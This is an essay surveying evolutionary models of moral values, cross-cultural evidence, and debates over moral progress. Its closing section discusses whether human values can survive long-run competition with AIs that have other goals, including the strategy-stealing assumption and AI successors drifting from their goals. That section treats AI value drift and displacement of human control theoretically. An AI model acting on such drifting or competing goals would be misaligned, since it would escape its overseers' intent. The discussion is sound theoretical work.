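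Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that even a rare chance to see a partner's preferences can undo an equilibrium in this way. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that the quality of the information matters more than how often it arrives. If a signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium (one in which a lone deviator would do worse) stays stable, even if people always receive the signal.

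People can also learn how a partner behaves without seeing what the partner wants. In Torsell's model, pairs of agents divide ten units in each of fifty rounds, and each agent may demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5. Agents count their partner's past demands and choose the best reply. Some agents are selfish. Others are fair-minded, and their satisfaction falls by a quarter of the gap between the two shares. Two selfish agents earn about 228 each in total. When a selfish agent meets a fair-minded one, the selfish agent earns 223 and the fair-minded one 236. Two fair-minded agents earn 234 each.

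Fair-minded pairs reach an agreement after about three rounds, compared with six for selfish pairs. A fair-minded agent is also slower to give in to a greedy demand, so when a mixed pair does settle on unequal shares, which is rare, the selfish agent usually gets the smaller one. The fair-minded type therefore earns more against either kind of partner, and it takes over from any starting mix that includes it. This is an advantage for fairness when preferences are hidden, but Torsell's result covers only these two types. It doesn't cover an agent who always demands 7.5, and both types would learn to give way to that agent.

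### The theorem about *homo moralis*

In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) kept preferences hidden but dropped the assumption of random pairing. In their model, members of a large population meet in pairs to play a game with the same strategies available to both players. Someone who plays x against y receives a material payoff of π(x, y). A person's utility can be any continuous function of the two strategies, even one unrelated to π.

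One possible type is *homo moralis*, whose utility is

u(x, y) = (1 − k)·π(x, y) + k·π(x, x).

The first part is the person's own payoff. The second is the payoff each person would get if everyone played x, which corresponds to the question "what if everybody did that?" The number k, between 0 and 1, is the degree of morality. At k = 0 the person is completely selfish. At k = 1 she does what would be best if all did the same, whatever she expects her partner to do. Alger and Weibull call this extreme *homo kantiensis*, after Immanuel Kant.

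Here the index of assortativity, again written σ, measures the tendency of like to meet like. It is the probability that a resident meets another resident minus the probability that a newcomer with different preferences meets a resident, in the limit as newcomers become extremely rare. In that limit, it also equals the probability that a newcomer meets another newcomer. A resident type is stable against a type of newcomer if, whenever the newcomers are rare enough, the residents earn strictly more than the newcomers in every equilibrium.

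The theorem has two parts:

- *Homo moralis* with k = σ is stable against every type that would not behave as it does, provided that it has only one best reply to each strategy it might settle on.
- Suppose that for every strategy there is a possible type that always prefers it. Then any type that settles on a single strategy is unstable if *homo moralis* with k = σ would not settle on that strategy.

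In the proof, residents play x and a rare newcomer plays y. The newcomer meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and another newcomer with probability σ, so its average payoff is (1 − σ)·π(y, x) + σ·π(y, y). This is also the utility that *homo moralis* with k = σ would get from playing y. The residents already play the strategy that maximises this utility, so a newcomer who plays anything else earns less than they do.

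In the donation game, let x be 1 for giving and 0 for keeping, and let y be the partner's choice. Ignoring outside income, the payoff is 3y − x, and if both people chose x each would get 2x. The utility of *homo moralis* is therefore

(1 − k)(3y − x) + 2kx = 3(1 − k)y + (3k − 1)x.

The partner's choice affects how happy she is but not what she should do. She gives if k is above 1/3 and keeps if it is below. Since the stable k equals σ, giving is stable when σ × 3 is greater than 1. This is Hamilton's rule with assortativity in place of relatedness. Full siblings, for whom σ is 1/2, will give.

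In other games, morality changes behaviour gradually. In the hawk–dove game, two animals contest a prize. If both play hawk, they fight, and the fight does more harm than the prize is worth. A population with degree of morality k plays hawk (1 − k)/(1 + k) times as often as a selfish one, so it plays hawk half as often when k is 1/3.

The theorem constrains people's behaviour but not their motives. Among siblings playing the donation game, *homo moralis* with k = 1/2 gives, but so do a person with k = 0.9 and someone who thinks that God commands it. They all earn the same, so selection in that game doesn't favour any of them over the others. When nobody's choice affects anyone else's payoff, complete selfishness is stable even if σ is high.

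Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) raise more serious problems in *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists*. They give a counterexample to the central result, along with a way to repair it, and show that the result fails if agents can settle on equilibria in which they randomise. In that case any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism, which gives weight to the other person's payoff. Ordinary altruists can behave differently from *homo kantiensis*. If it takes two people to push a car out of the mud and the other person won't push, an altruist sees no point in pushing alone, whereas *homo kantiensis* pushes anyway.

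The other difficulty is where σ comes from. Alger and Weibull treat it as given, but what people value affects whom they befriend, hire and marry. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) describes the approach as incomplete until it accounts for this effect. Jonathan Newton found in 2017 that Alger and Weibull's results don't hold if assortativity can evolve. Even with a fixed σ, selfishness is the stable type when people deal with strangers drawn at random from a city and can't see one another's values, because σ is then near zero.

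### Which moral foundations can survive?

*Homo moralis* has a single moral parameter, which is the same for everyone in a stable population. People seem to vary in more ways. According to moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed, moral judgement rests on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and individuals weigh these differently.

Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, tested whether the five could survive selection. They used "fitness games", in which two randomly paired players each choose between two actions and the results determine their reproductive success. Each foundation adds a bonus to certain outcomes, on top of the material payoff. Players can see each other's preferences, unlike in Alger and Weibull's model. The last column of this table applies the definitions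 to the donation game:

| Foundation | What earns the bonus | What it favours in the donation game |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Making the other player as well off as possible | Always giving |
| Fairness | Making the payoffs as equal as possible | Giving to givers, keeping from keepers |
| Loyalty | Helping players who do what would be best if both did it, and harming those who don't | Giving to givers, keeping from keepers |
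| Authority | Getting as far ahead of the other player as possible | Always keeping |
| Sanctity | Doing what would be best if both did it, whatever the other player does | Always giving |

All five foundations are stable in some games, and every game has at least two stable foundations. Fairness, unlike care, is stable in every game. Together, the five can generate every stable pattern of preferences in these games, but so can either of two smaller sets, each of which combines care or fairness with one of the other three. Someone designing a moral code to make a population as successful as possible would need only fairness or loyalty.

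Avataneo and colleagues also examined "moral overdrive", in which the moral bonus is so large that material payoffs no longer affect a person's choices. Each foundation can survive in overdrive in at least one game, but a stable foundation in overdrive never leaves the population better off than selfish play would.

In the donation game, an overwhelming taste for fairness can be less stable than a moderate one. Suppose people care so much about fairness, meaning matching their partner's behaviour, that money is irrelevant to them, and everyone knows this. They give to each other and earn 2 each. Then a newcomer arrives who visibly gives only nine times out of ten. The residents still give to him every time, because that is the likeliest way to match him. He averages 2.1, so his type spreads. If the residents' taste for fairness had been only just strong enough to make them give to reliable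 givers, they would have refused to give to him.

The model defines some of Haidt's moral foundations narrowly. "Authority" is a wish to be ahead of others, without deference or respect for rank, which Avataneo and colleagues admit is only part of the idea. "Sanctity" is complete selflessness, which many people who care about purity would not recognise. The results are about five patterns of reward, and they apply to Haidt's foundations only as far as these definitions fit. But Avataneo and colleagues did use the model to predict that more market-oriented societies should have more sanctity and less care, and they found support for this in the World Values Survey.

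### Codes that punish and codes that reward

None of these models includes conflict between groups, which Darwin thought had helped to shape the moral sense. Kuzmics and Rodriguez-Sickert (2006) model such conflict in *The Evolution of Moral Codes of Behavior*. Each member of a society chooses an action and holds a moral code, which is a list of actions to punish in others. In their main example, when two cooperators meet, they earn 3 each, and when two defectors meet, they earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns nothing. Punishment reduces the offender's payoff by 2 and the punisher's by 1.

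Members tend to switch to whatever does better in their own society, and occasionally someone changes at random. Societies also go to war. Only the stronger side can win, and strength is usually the average payoff. An exact copy of the winner then replaces the loser.

A single society can't keep a punishing code in the long run. While everybody cooperates, punishers have nobody to punish, so they do no better or worse than cooperators who wouldn't punish a defector, and their numbers drift. Once fewer than half of the members punish defectors, defecting becomes the better strategy and soon everyone defects. To restore the code, about half of the society would have to start cooperating and punishing by mistake at the same time.

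With many societies, cooperation can become the more likely outcome. For one society to start cooperating by chance, half its members must make mistakes at the same time. That society then grows strong, and copies of it replace the others. Cooperation ends only if a mistake occurs in every society at once, because otherwise the remaining cooperators win the wars and restore the code. Cooperation therefore prevails if the number of societies is greater than half the number of people in each. For societies of 100 people, that means more than 50 societies.

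The code that emerges punishes only harmful acts that are also tempting. In Kuzmics and Rodriguez-Sickert's example, the code has to punish drug dealing, which profits the dealer, but need not punish drug abuse that harms the user as well as society.

Codes that reward good behaviour never become established in this model, however many societies there are. Unlike a threat of punishment, which uses no resources while everyone obeys, a promise of reward uses them every time someone behaves well. The better people behave, the more anyone can gain by quietly ceasing to reward them.

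Kuzmics and Rodriguez-Sickert call competition between societies their most crucial assumption, and they assume an extreme form of it, in which conquerors replace the defeated member for member. Real conquerors seldom do this, and sometimes they adopt the values of the people they conquer, as the Mongol rulers of Persia did when they converted to Islam. The proof also applies in the limit where mistakes are extremely rare, so the winning code could take a very long time to prevail. The wars select for strength. If strength means average income, the winning code makes people better off, but if it means readiness to die in battle, the same mathematics favours a code that punishes cowards and pacifists.

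### One moral attractor, several or none?

Alger and Weibull's theorem is the strongest argument for a single attractor. For a given σ and a game in which *homo moralis* would settle on only one strategy, it identifies one stable way to behave. But σ differs between families, villages and anonymous markets, so the theorem predicts different conduct in each. It also guarantees only that residents can resist a small number of newcomers. It does not estimate how many starting points lead to that state, whereas Skyrms's simulations do so for equal division.

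Some populations have no attractor. Suppose pairs play the donation game ten times on average, σ is 0.1, and keeping track of cheats lowers the payoff of a follower of tit for tat by 0.5 per partner. When everyone follows tit for tat, nobody cheats, so unconditional givers spread because they avoid this loss. Keepers then exploit the givers and replace them. Once nearly everyone is a keeper, the few remaining followers of tit for tat do best because they sometimes meet one another, and the cycle starts again. Under the replicator equation, this population never settles, and its swings grow wider.

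The most common result is several attractors, and there are general reasons to expect this. According to the folk theorem in game theory, if people are likely enough to keep meeting, almost any pattern of behaviour can be an equilibrium, as long as it gives each person more than the minimum the others could force them down to. Threats of punishment can uphold a pointless taboo as easily as a rule against theft. Competition between groups may eliminate the most wasteful of these codes, but only under conditions that real societies may not meet.

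The theory is more informative about which values don't last than about which do. If preferences are hidden, partners are random and nobody meets twice, a code of keeping what you have displaces a code of giving to everyone. Generosity can survive when enough of its benefits go to other generous people, which can happen when people deal with relatives or neighbours, meet repeatedly, or can see each other's motives. Whether this condition holds depends on how a society is arranged, and cruel codes can meet it as well as kind ones. For example, a gang meets it if its members share everything with each other and rob everyone else.

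## Do simulated populations and human societies converge on moral values?

In game-theoretic models, many moral codes can last. Which one a population reaches depends on things the models mostly leave out, such as how people raise children, judge strangers and change their minds. Two computer simulations include some of these. Anthropology and history provide a harder test of convergence, because real societies have had thousands of years to settle on the same values.

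### Four codes among simulated hunter-gatherers

In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) had large language models (AI systems that produce text) play members of a prehistoric band. Each agent has health points that run down over time. Gathering plants safely restores a few points. Hunting restores more, but a failed hunt injures the hunter. Agents who hunt together succeed more often. Agents can also talk, share food, rob, fight and have children, who inherit their parents' moral code unchanged.

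Each agent holds one of four moral codes. Universal agents help everyone and harm nobody, even when others exploit them. Reciprocal agents help those who treat them well in return. Kin-focused agents care only about their families. Selfish agents have children but don't look after them. Every run starts with two agents of each type, and a code survives if any agent still holds it at step 80. More than one code can survive the same run.

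| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden moral codes | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the baseline, food is plentiful, agents get two rounds of talk before they act, and everyone can see everyone else's moral code. Kin-focused agents do well there because they accept help from universal agents and spend the surplus on their own children, until the family is large enough to support itself. With less time to talk, they do worse because they want a firm promise before they risk a joint hunt and often don't get one. When food is scarce, reciprocal agents hunt together and keep freeloaders out, while selfish agents attack one another as rivals. When moral codes are hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistake a friend for a cheat,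 an error universal agents avoid because they don't try to tell the two apart.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that selection favours cooperation and strongly disfavours selfishness in every setting. The second claim is too strong, since selfish agents survived as many baseline runs as reciprocal ones. Most of the other differences are also small. Under scarcity, the reciprocal code's lead over the universal one is a single run, and each code starts with two founders, so a few bad hunts can wipe it out. The clearest result is that the kin-focused code survived six of eight baseline runs but none of the eight runs with scarce food or less talk.

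The design also puts selfish agents at a disadvantage. Newborns start with very little health and usually need food from a parent, which selfish parents never provide. Zhou and colleagues defined selfishness this way because a purely selfish agent would have no interest in children, and one that fed its children would count as kin-focused. But this means the simulation doesn't test the kind of selfishness people usually worry about, which is compatible with being a devoted parent. Agents also can't change their values, because each one is instructed to follow its moral code and check its plans against it. Kin-focused agents also did best in the baseline when the simulation used two other language models. However, all three models were trained on human writing, so the way they simulate selfish people may partly reflect fiction.

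### Agents who choose their own preferences

In *Moral Enhancement*, agents change their values by taking hypothetical drugs that let them choose how much they care about their own benefit and other people's. Prosocial agents want both themselves and others to do well. Competitors want to do well and want others to do badly, martyrs want the reverse, and sadomasochists want everyone to do badly, including themselves.

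A typical run has 100 agents and 5,000 rounds. In each round, every agent plays ten games with random partners, usually with random payoffs. Each agent then shifts its preferences part of the way towards those of another that seems more successful. It also has a 1 per cent chance of having one of its preferences change at random.

When poverty had no consequences, populations with random starting preferences ended up with either nearly everyone prosocial or nearly everyone sadomasochistic.

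If a prosocial agent's satisfaction is half its own payoff plus half its partner's, two such agents who gain 4 each both have a satisfaction of 4. For sadomasochists the signs are reversed, so two who lose 4 each are just as satisfied as the prosocial pair. Two competitors can't both be satisfied, nor can two martyrs, because whatever pleases one displeases the other by the same amount. Agents who copy satisfied agents therefore drift towards preferences that a whole population can satisfy at once, however low the payoffs.

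When the simulation removed the poorest 5 per cent of agents, the sadomasochist state almost always became unstable and the prosocial one remained. When it removed only about 1 per cent, the population became a shifting mixture of prosocial and sadistic agents. *Moral Enhancement* suggests that the realistic figure is below 5 per cent and quite possibly below 1, since even the poorest people in most developed countries have fairly low death rates. The reassuring result therefore depends on harsher conditions than those in which people might actually take such drugs.

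In the main version of the simulation, whenever poverty removed an agent, one with typical human preferences replaced it. This pushes the population in a prosocial direction, because most people are already fairly prosocial. But the results were much the same when the replacement was a copy of a random agent. The choice of game mattered more. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations swung between cooperation and defection. Satisfaction sometimes fell as cooperation rose, because agents who had adapted to a hostile society disliked the friendlier one.

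A separate calculation modelled a single agent with foresight. Among typical humans, an individualist who cares only about its own payoff would get more of what it wants by becoming more prosocial, since this makes mutually beneficial deals easier. An altruist who cares only about others would also do better by giving some weight to its own payoff, while a prosocial agent would have no reason to change.

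Neither simulation includes rival groups. *Moral Enhancement* acknowledges that including them could overturn its results. It cites models by the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis in which cooperation evolved only alongside hostility to outsiders. A population that was kind to everyone might lose to one that was kind only to its own members.

### What human societies have in common

Human societies do seem to agree that some kinds of cooperation are good. Morality-as-cooperation, a theory that Zhou and colleagues review, identifies seven kinds: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting other people's property. In 2019 Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory on ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies. They found 962 judgements of whether these kinds of behaviour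 were good or bad, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone.

This is good evidence that societies rarely condemn cooperation as such. It tells us much less about what they do when the seven conflict, as when an official has to choose between a cousin and a better-qualified stranger. Bravery and deference can also serve a slave-raiding kingdom as well as they serve a republic. And because Curry and his colleagues searched for these seven kinds of behaviour, they couldn't have found shared values outside the list.

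In *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold*, Singh (2025) looks at whole traditions. His "super-attractors" are complex practices that appear in nearly every society, including marriage, shamanism and institutions of justice. He uses "attractor" in Sperber's sense, to mean a form that people keep recreating.

Singh explains these traditions by what he calls subjective selection, in which people keep the practices that seem to achieve their goals. People everywhere arrive at similar practices because they have similar goals and judge success in similar ways. Many societies, for example, have a procedure for making a wrongdoer compensate the victim. Singh thinks its main purpose is often to let the two sides cooperate again. In his example from northern Somalia, groups of up to several thousand people shared the cost of blood money after a killing.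 Each member might pay almost nothing, so the system did little to deter murder, but it could end a feud.

Beliefs about divine punishment fit the same account. The Mentawai of Indonesia believe in a water spirit that oversees the sharing of food, which their ordinary justice doesn't regulate. In Singh's view, people encourage such beliefs because they expect others to behave better as a result, and the beliefs can spread even if that expectation is wrong.

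Singh gives three reasons to doubt that descent from one ancestral culture in Africa fully explains these traditions. People copy traditions imperfectly, so something must have kept them recognisable over tens of thousands of years. The details also vary a great deal, which suggests repeated invention. And some populations may have lost much of their culture and then rebuilt it. His best candidate is the Andaman Islanders, who had marriage, shamans, initiation rites and origin myths, even though their ancestors seem to have gone through a severe population collapse and then lived in isolation. Singh calls this case speculative, and pirates and a British penal colony had reached the islands before any ethnographer studied them carefully.

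Shamanism is a reason to be cautious about treating agreement as evidence of truth. One survey found shamans in more than 90 per cent of 47 societies, and governments and religious authorities have repeatedly failed to stamp them out. Shamans can't control the weather, but people converged on them because they badly want some control over rain and disease, and because a person in a trance seems like a plausible go-between with the spirits.

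*Moral progress as a counter-attractor* (2026), a published commentary on Singh's article, objects that his theory leaves out some of the most important moral changes. It argues that when societies extend moral status to more people, or give up cruel punishments, they depart on principle from what is useful to their own group. It attributes these changes to empathy, reflection that overrides habit, and institutions that support both.

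Whether this is an objection depends on what counts as a goal. If relieving a stranger's suffering can be one, then abolitionists were pursuing their goals, and Singh's theory covers them. But the theory then predicts less, because it doesn't explain why that goal became so much more common in some centuries than in others. A move away from old practices also doesn't show that the new values are an attractor. That would require evidence that societies return to those values after being pushed away from them.

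### Huemer's argument from the liberal trend

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) thinks liberal values have spread because they are true. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, he defines liberalism broadly, as recognising people's moral equality, respecting the dignity of the individual and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with going to war to capture slaves, but slavery is now illegal in every country. The murder rate in Europe has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were when Huemer wrote.

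Huemer argues that evolution can't explain this trend towards liberal values. If liberal values help people reproduce, they should have appeared long ago, since humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years. If they don't, natural selection may explain the cruelty of the past but not its decline. The remaining possibility is that they began to help only recently, but a fall in racists' birth rates doesn't explain why the United States abolished its racial segregation laws in the 1960s.

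Culture can change that fast, but Huemer asks why so many cultures changed in the same direction. Lincoln's need to win a war can explain American emancipation, but not why slavery ended everywhere else, or why votes for women, the rejection of torture and the end of empires came in the same few centuries. Huemer thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if these changes had unrelated causes, because they all express the idea of equal respect for persons. He compares the trend to science. Ancient peoples had very different accounts of how the Earth formed, but astronomers in Egypt and Japan now agree because they have discovered how it happened.

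Shamanism shows that convergence alone isn't enough for this argument, but Huemer has a good answer. Belief in magic fits a common human bias, whereas liberal beliefs often go against the biases we would expect from genes and culture. People tend to favour their own group and admire its conquests, yet they came to believe in equality. His argument therefore depends on whether anything other than the truth could have led them to that belief.

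### Self-interest, safety and empathy

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, Cofnas (2020) argues that several things could. He starts by disputing the timeline. In every nomadic foraging society that anthropologists have observed, men refuse to take orders from one another, and the group shares the meat of large animals. On this account, early humans overthrew their dominant males, farming brought hierarchy back, and modern liberalism is partly a return to older values. Recent foragers may be a poor guide to the distant past, since many live on land that farmers didn't want. But if the account is roughly right, most of human history was less illiberal than Huemer supposes, at least within groups.

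The simplest force is self-interest. Most people in a hierarchy are far from the top and would gain from equal treatment, so they push for it when they can. People who win rights this way often deny them to others. The French revolutionaries proclaimed liberty and equality in 1789, but in 1793 they banned women's political clubs and executed Olympe de Gouges, who had written a declaration of the rights of women. Cofnas asks why people who had recognised a truth about human equality would have failed to apply it to women. Huemer could reply that people often discover truths in stages. Still, once men had demanded equality for themselves, women had an obvious reason to demand it too, whether or not either group had discovered a moral truth.

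Self-interest also fits the present limits of the trend. Most countries accept, at least in principle, that their own citizens are equals, but no mainstream politician proposes sharing the national budget with the whole world according to need. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters, 57 per cent thought the government spent too much on foreign aid and 6 per cent thought too little. Immigration practice may even have become less liberal, since before 1914 people could cross many borders without a passport. Any truth about the equal worth of persons would apply to foreigners too, but people have gone furthest in extending equality to those who can vote, strike or revolt.

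A fall in violence may not require moral discovery either, because people can hate living with violence and still be unable to stop it. Among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, war causes about 42 per cent of male deaths. One warrior told an anthropologist, "We are tired of fighting. We don't want to kill anymore," but he didn't trust the other side to stop. A government strong enough to punish attackers removes the fear of being attacked. The American murder rate fell by about half from the 1990s, but probably not because Americans came to disapprove of murder much more.

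Cofnas attributes much of free people's campaign against slavery to empathy, which abolitionists deliberately aroused with drawings of slave ships and with Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. Self-interest and better policing don't explain the campaign. Safer societies may strengthen empathy, since people who seldom see violence find it more shocking, though Cofnas concedes that this is difficult to test directly. He has better evidence that norms last when emotions support them. The philosopher Shaun Nichols found that medieval etiquette rules against disgusting acts were much more likely to survive to the present than rules against acts that disgusted nobody. Rules against cruelty may last for the same reason. Nichols's study is a rare test, using historical evidence, of whether a norm's content explains its survival.

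A realist can accept all this and say that empathy is how people perceive that cruelty is wrong. Cofnas answers that natural selection can explain empathy without appealing to moral truth, because empathy helps people care for relatives and partners. That answer relies on an evolutionary debunking argument, so it is only as strong as such arguments. It also assumes that the wrongness of slavery is something beyond the suffering that empathy detects, which some moral naturalists deny. *Moral Teleology*, a book on moral progress, similarly concludes that cultural evolution, not moral realism, explains the modern changes that people welcome.

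### How harmful norms become entrenched

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think a sense of threat controls how widely people extend moral concern. As Cofnas summarises their theory, strangers could infect or attack our ancestors, but could also offer trade and marriage partners, so humans evolved to respond to signs of either danger or opportunity. People develop a morality that favours their own group when they feel threatened by outsiders, and can develop a more inclusive one when they feel safe.

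Huemer considers a similar idea, that some genes make people liberal when their society is advanced and prosperous, but objects that such societies are too recent for people to have evolved a response to them. This objection doesn't work against Buchanan and Powell, because dangerous neighbours and useful ones both existed in the Stone Age. Cofnas's objection is better. He argues that a sense of threat can't explain every kind of exclusion, since men oppressed women without seeing them as a disease-ridden enemy tribe. But Buchanan and Powell argue that the victims' self-interest can't explain the growing concern for animals, which can't organise or bargain.

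If they are right, inclusive values are fragile. A war or an epidemic could reverse them, and so could a convincing lie, such as a politician's claim that a minority carries disease or is plotting against everyone else. The resulting hostility may provoke retaliation, which seems to confirm the lie.

Competition between groups can entrench harmful norms as well as remove them. The average early farmer was probably less healthy than the average forager, and had to obey masters. But farming feeds far more people from the same land, including soldiers, and farming states destroyed or absorbed the foragers they met. Hierarchy spread because hierarchical societies outcompeted others, even if most of their members would have been better off without it.

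Singh points out that competition between groups can't eliminate a harmful belief if every group has it, because no group has the advantage of lacking it. Beliefs about witches may arise in every group because they appeal to people looking for someone to blame for a misfortune. Even if one group lost these beliefs and prospered, they might soon return.

A harmful custom can also persist because anyone who gives it up alone is worse off. The political scientist Gerry Mackie explained foot-binding in China this way. Parents crippled their daughters because families looked for wives with bound feet, and a girl whose parents refused might never marry. The custom lasted for centuries, then collapsed within a generation or so in many places after reformers set up associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. A norm can therefore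 be very stable even when most of its followers would gladly abandon it.

### Drift, contact and a short record

The economist Robin Hanson replies to Huemer differently in *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He suggests that people in industrial societies are in many ways returning to forager values as they become richer. He and Cofnas agree about the direction of change. Huemer objects to such explanations because past aristocrats were rich and secure but not at all liberal. This objection isn't decisive, because aristocrats had much to lose from equality.

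Hanson has since developed a more worrying account, which he calls cultural drift. Values are always changing, and selection removes the harmful changes only if there are many separate cultures and some of them fail. War, famine and disease used to cause some to fail. Today there are fewer distinct cultures, they copy one another, and they rarely die out, while values change faster than before. Hanson sees low birth rates as a sign that values now dominant in much of the world are bad at sustaining the populations that hold them.

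If he is right, the popularity of liberal values is no evidence that selection favours them. They could be like system B in the decay model, which was in the majority for many generations before almost disappearing. One objection is that drift should send societies in different directions, whereas the liberal trend has mostly gone one way. This would be a strong objection if the societies were independent, but in a closely connected world, a single drifting culture can move them all in the same direction.

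Huemer's argument has the same weakness, because the 49 countries whose dates for abolishing slavery he charts did not all abolish it independently. The sultan of Zanzibar, for example, closed his slave market in 1873 because Britain threatened a naval blockade. Campaigns on different issues also borrowed from one another. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the state's new constitution, which declared all men free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Once people had accepted an argument for equality in one case, others could use it in the next, so it is not very surprising that the reforms came close together and fit a single idea.

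The spread of liberal values through contact between societies doesn't prove them false, since true theories in astronomy spread that way too. But astronomers in Japan can check a European theory with their own telescopes. Huemer thinks moral intuition allows a similar check, which his critics dispute. Contact also doesn't explain why liberal societies influenced the others instead of the reverse. Part of the explanation is that Britain and then the United States were the strongest powers of their time. If the Axis had won the Second World War, societies might have converged on hierarchy instead.

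Most countries gave up slavery in about two centuries, which counts against the explanation that societies without slavery replaced those with it. Singh cites an estimate, based on how often groups in New Guinea died out, that a single helpful custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread by one group replacing another. Persuasion, imitation and pressure therefore probably did more to end slavery than the extinction of slaveholding societies.

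Two centuries is only about eight generations, too short a time to tell an attractor from a passing phase. The best evidence would be societies that abandoned liberal values and then returned to them without outside force. Spain and Portugal became democracies in the 1970s after decades of dictatorship, although they had democratic neighbours to imitate and good economic reasons to do so. In Afghanistan, the Taliban returned to power in 2021 and closed most secondary schools to girls. The norms Curry and his colleagues studied are better candidates for attractors, because they appear in societies with very different histories and ways of life. Those norms include loyalty to one's group and deference to superiors, but not the equality of all human beings.

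## Would long-run competition keep or remove values we recognise as good?

The liberal trend is too recent to show where values settle in the long run, so we have to rely on theory. Most of the theorists write about artificial intelligence and settling space. Machines could pass through many more generations than people have, and space would give them room to keep competing. The theorists' debate starts from an objection to the idea that selection acts on values at all.

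### Can any agent copy the winner?

Suppose two groups each own half of a continent. One wants to fill its land with happy people, and the other with paper clips. Each will end up with more of what it wants if it first builds factories, guards its borders and saves resources. Until they start spending those resources, the two groups may behave identically. Selection acts on behaviour, so if the groups behave alike, they have the same retention and neither gains on the other.

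*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) is the standard statement of this idea. Christiano, an AI researcher, asked whether people with good values could compete successfully with AIs that had other goals. If the assumption holds, they can, because any plan that would gain influence for the AIs would gain about as much for people who started with similar resources. Those people could then use their influence for whatever they liked.

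The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra mark never hurts the player who owns it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a mark anywhere, pretend to be the second player, and follow that strategy. If it called for a square she had already taken, she could mark any free square. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof works because the players can make the same moves and differ only in who starts. Real competitors differ in many other ways, so nobody can prove that good values will keep up with their rivals.

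People wouldn't have to compete themselves for their values to survive. A frail landowner can hire strong guards, who protect what she cares about even if they care only about their wages. Similarly, machines might one day do almost every job better than people without displacing human values, as long as they worked for people.

The objection also assumes that the saving can eventually stop. Suppose one group spends enough on things it enjoys to reduce its growth from 3 to 2 per cent a year. After about 700 years, it will have a thousandth of the resources of a rival that started with the same amount and spent nothing. The group could delay this spending until nobody could threaten it, but if that time never came, it would have to choose between enjoying its wealth and keeping its share of resources. Selection would then favour groups that saved for ever, whatever they were saving for.

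### The price of loyal successors

A patient agent must also keep the same goals until it uses the resources it has saved. Over thousands of years, it may change its mind or build successors that turn out not to share its goals, and guarding against this takes effort. An agent that is happy for any successor to have power doesn't need to make that effort, so agents with more particular goals can't fully copy its strategy.

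People already make sacrifices of this kind. Some give to charity while they are young because they fear they will care less later, and some religious believers avoid books that might weaken their faith. Countries that founded colonies often lost control of them, but some of those colonies became very powerful. A country that had refused to found any colony it couldn't control would have had less influence on the world.

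Even a small drain on resources can be decisive if it recurs. Suppose two groups would both double in size every generation, but one uses 5 per cent of everything it produces to check that its successors are loyal. After 100 generations, it will be only about 0.6 per cent as large as the other. If it had used the 5 per cent only once, it would have stayed at 95 per cent of the other's size. It therefore matters a great deal whether agents can secure loyalty permanently or have to do so again with every new design.

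Selection also works against too much carelessness about successors, because an agent whose successors are nothing like it has not passed on any of its values, including its willingness to take risks with successors. Selection should therefore favour an intermediate degree of loyalty. One speculation is that carelessness is most successful on a frontier, where whoever moves first can claim new land or exploit a new technology, while care is more successful in a settled region, where one group can grow only if another shrinks.

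One argument that values could escape competitive pressure is that human values change because people die and can't read each other's minds, and machines would have neither problem. Those advantages would help keep values stable, but machines could also redesign their own minds far more drastically than people can. Another argument is that a machine could keep its goals in a separate component and leave that component unchanged while it improved the rest. Present AI systems have no such component, and even if they did, its effect on behaviour could change when the rest of the system began to represent the world differently.

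A third answer relies on the orthogonality thesis, but that thesis is about which goals are possible, so it doesn't establish which ones last. An agent can also be rational without minding what its successors are like. If it simply wants them to have power, its goal is consistent and easier to achieve than most.

The most promising way to free values from competition is for one government or AI to become strong enough to stop the competition. Even then, its own officials or programs might compete with one another, and it would have to keep control over distances that light takes years to cross.

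If competition continues to shape values, it will be hard to build an AI that serves human wishes faithfully through thousands of redesigns while it competes with AIs that have no such duty. An AI obsessed with paper clips would find it just as hard to keep its goal. The result might resemble an alien species more than a universe of paper clips, and its values could still depend on where it started. Similarly, animals have competed fiercely for hundreds of millions of years and still have body plans inherited from very distant ancestors.

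### Hanson's prediction

In *On Evolved Values*, Robin Hanson predicts that after enough selection, our descendants will want to have descendants as an end in itself, and will know that they want this.

Hanson starts from the fact that evolution selects brains for actions that leave more descendants than their rivals. So far, human brains have done this with a jumble of habits and desires that worked in the environments where they evolved. Such desires can stop working when conditions change. Contraception, for example, lets people satisfy a desire for sex without having children, but it would not satisfy a desire for descendants as such. Hanson therefore expects the simple, explicit goal of having descendants to do better than the jumble in environments that vary and change.

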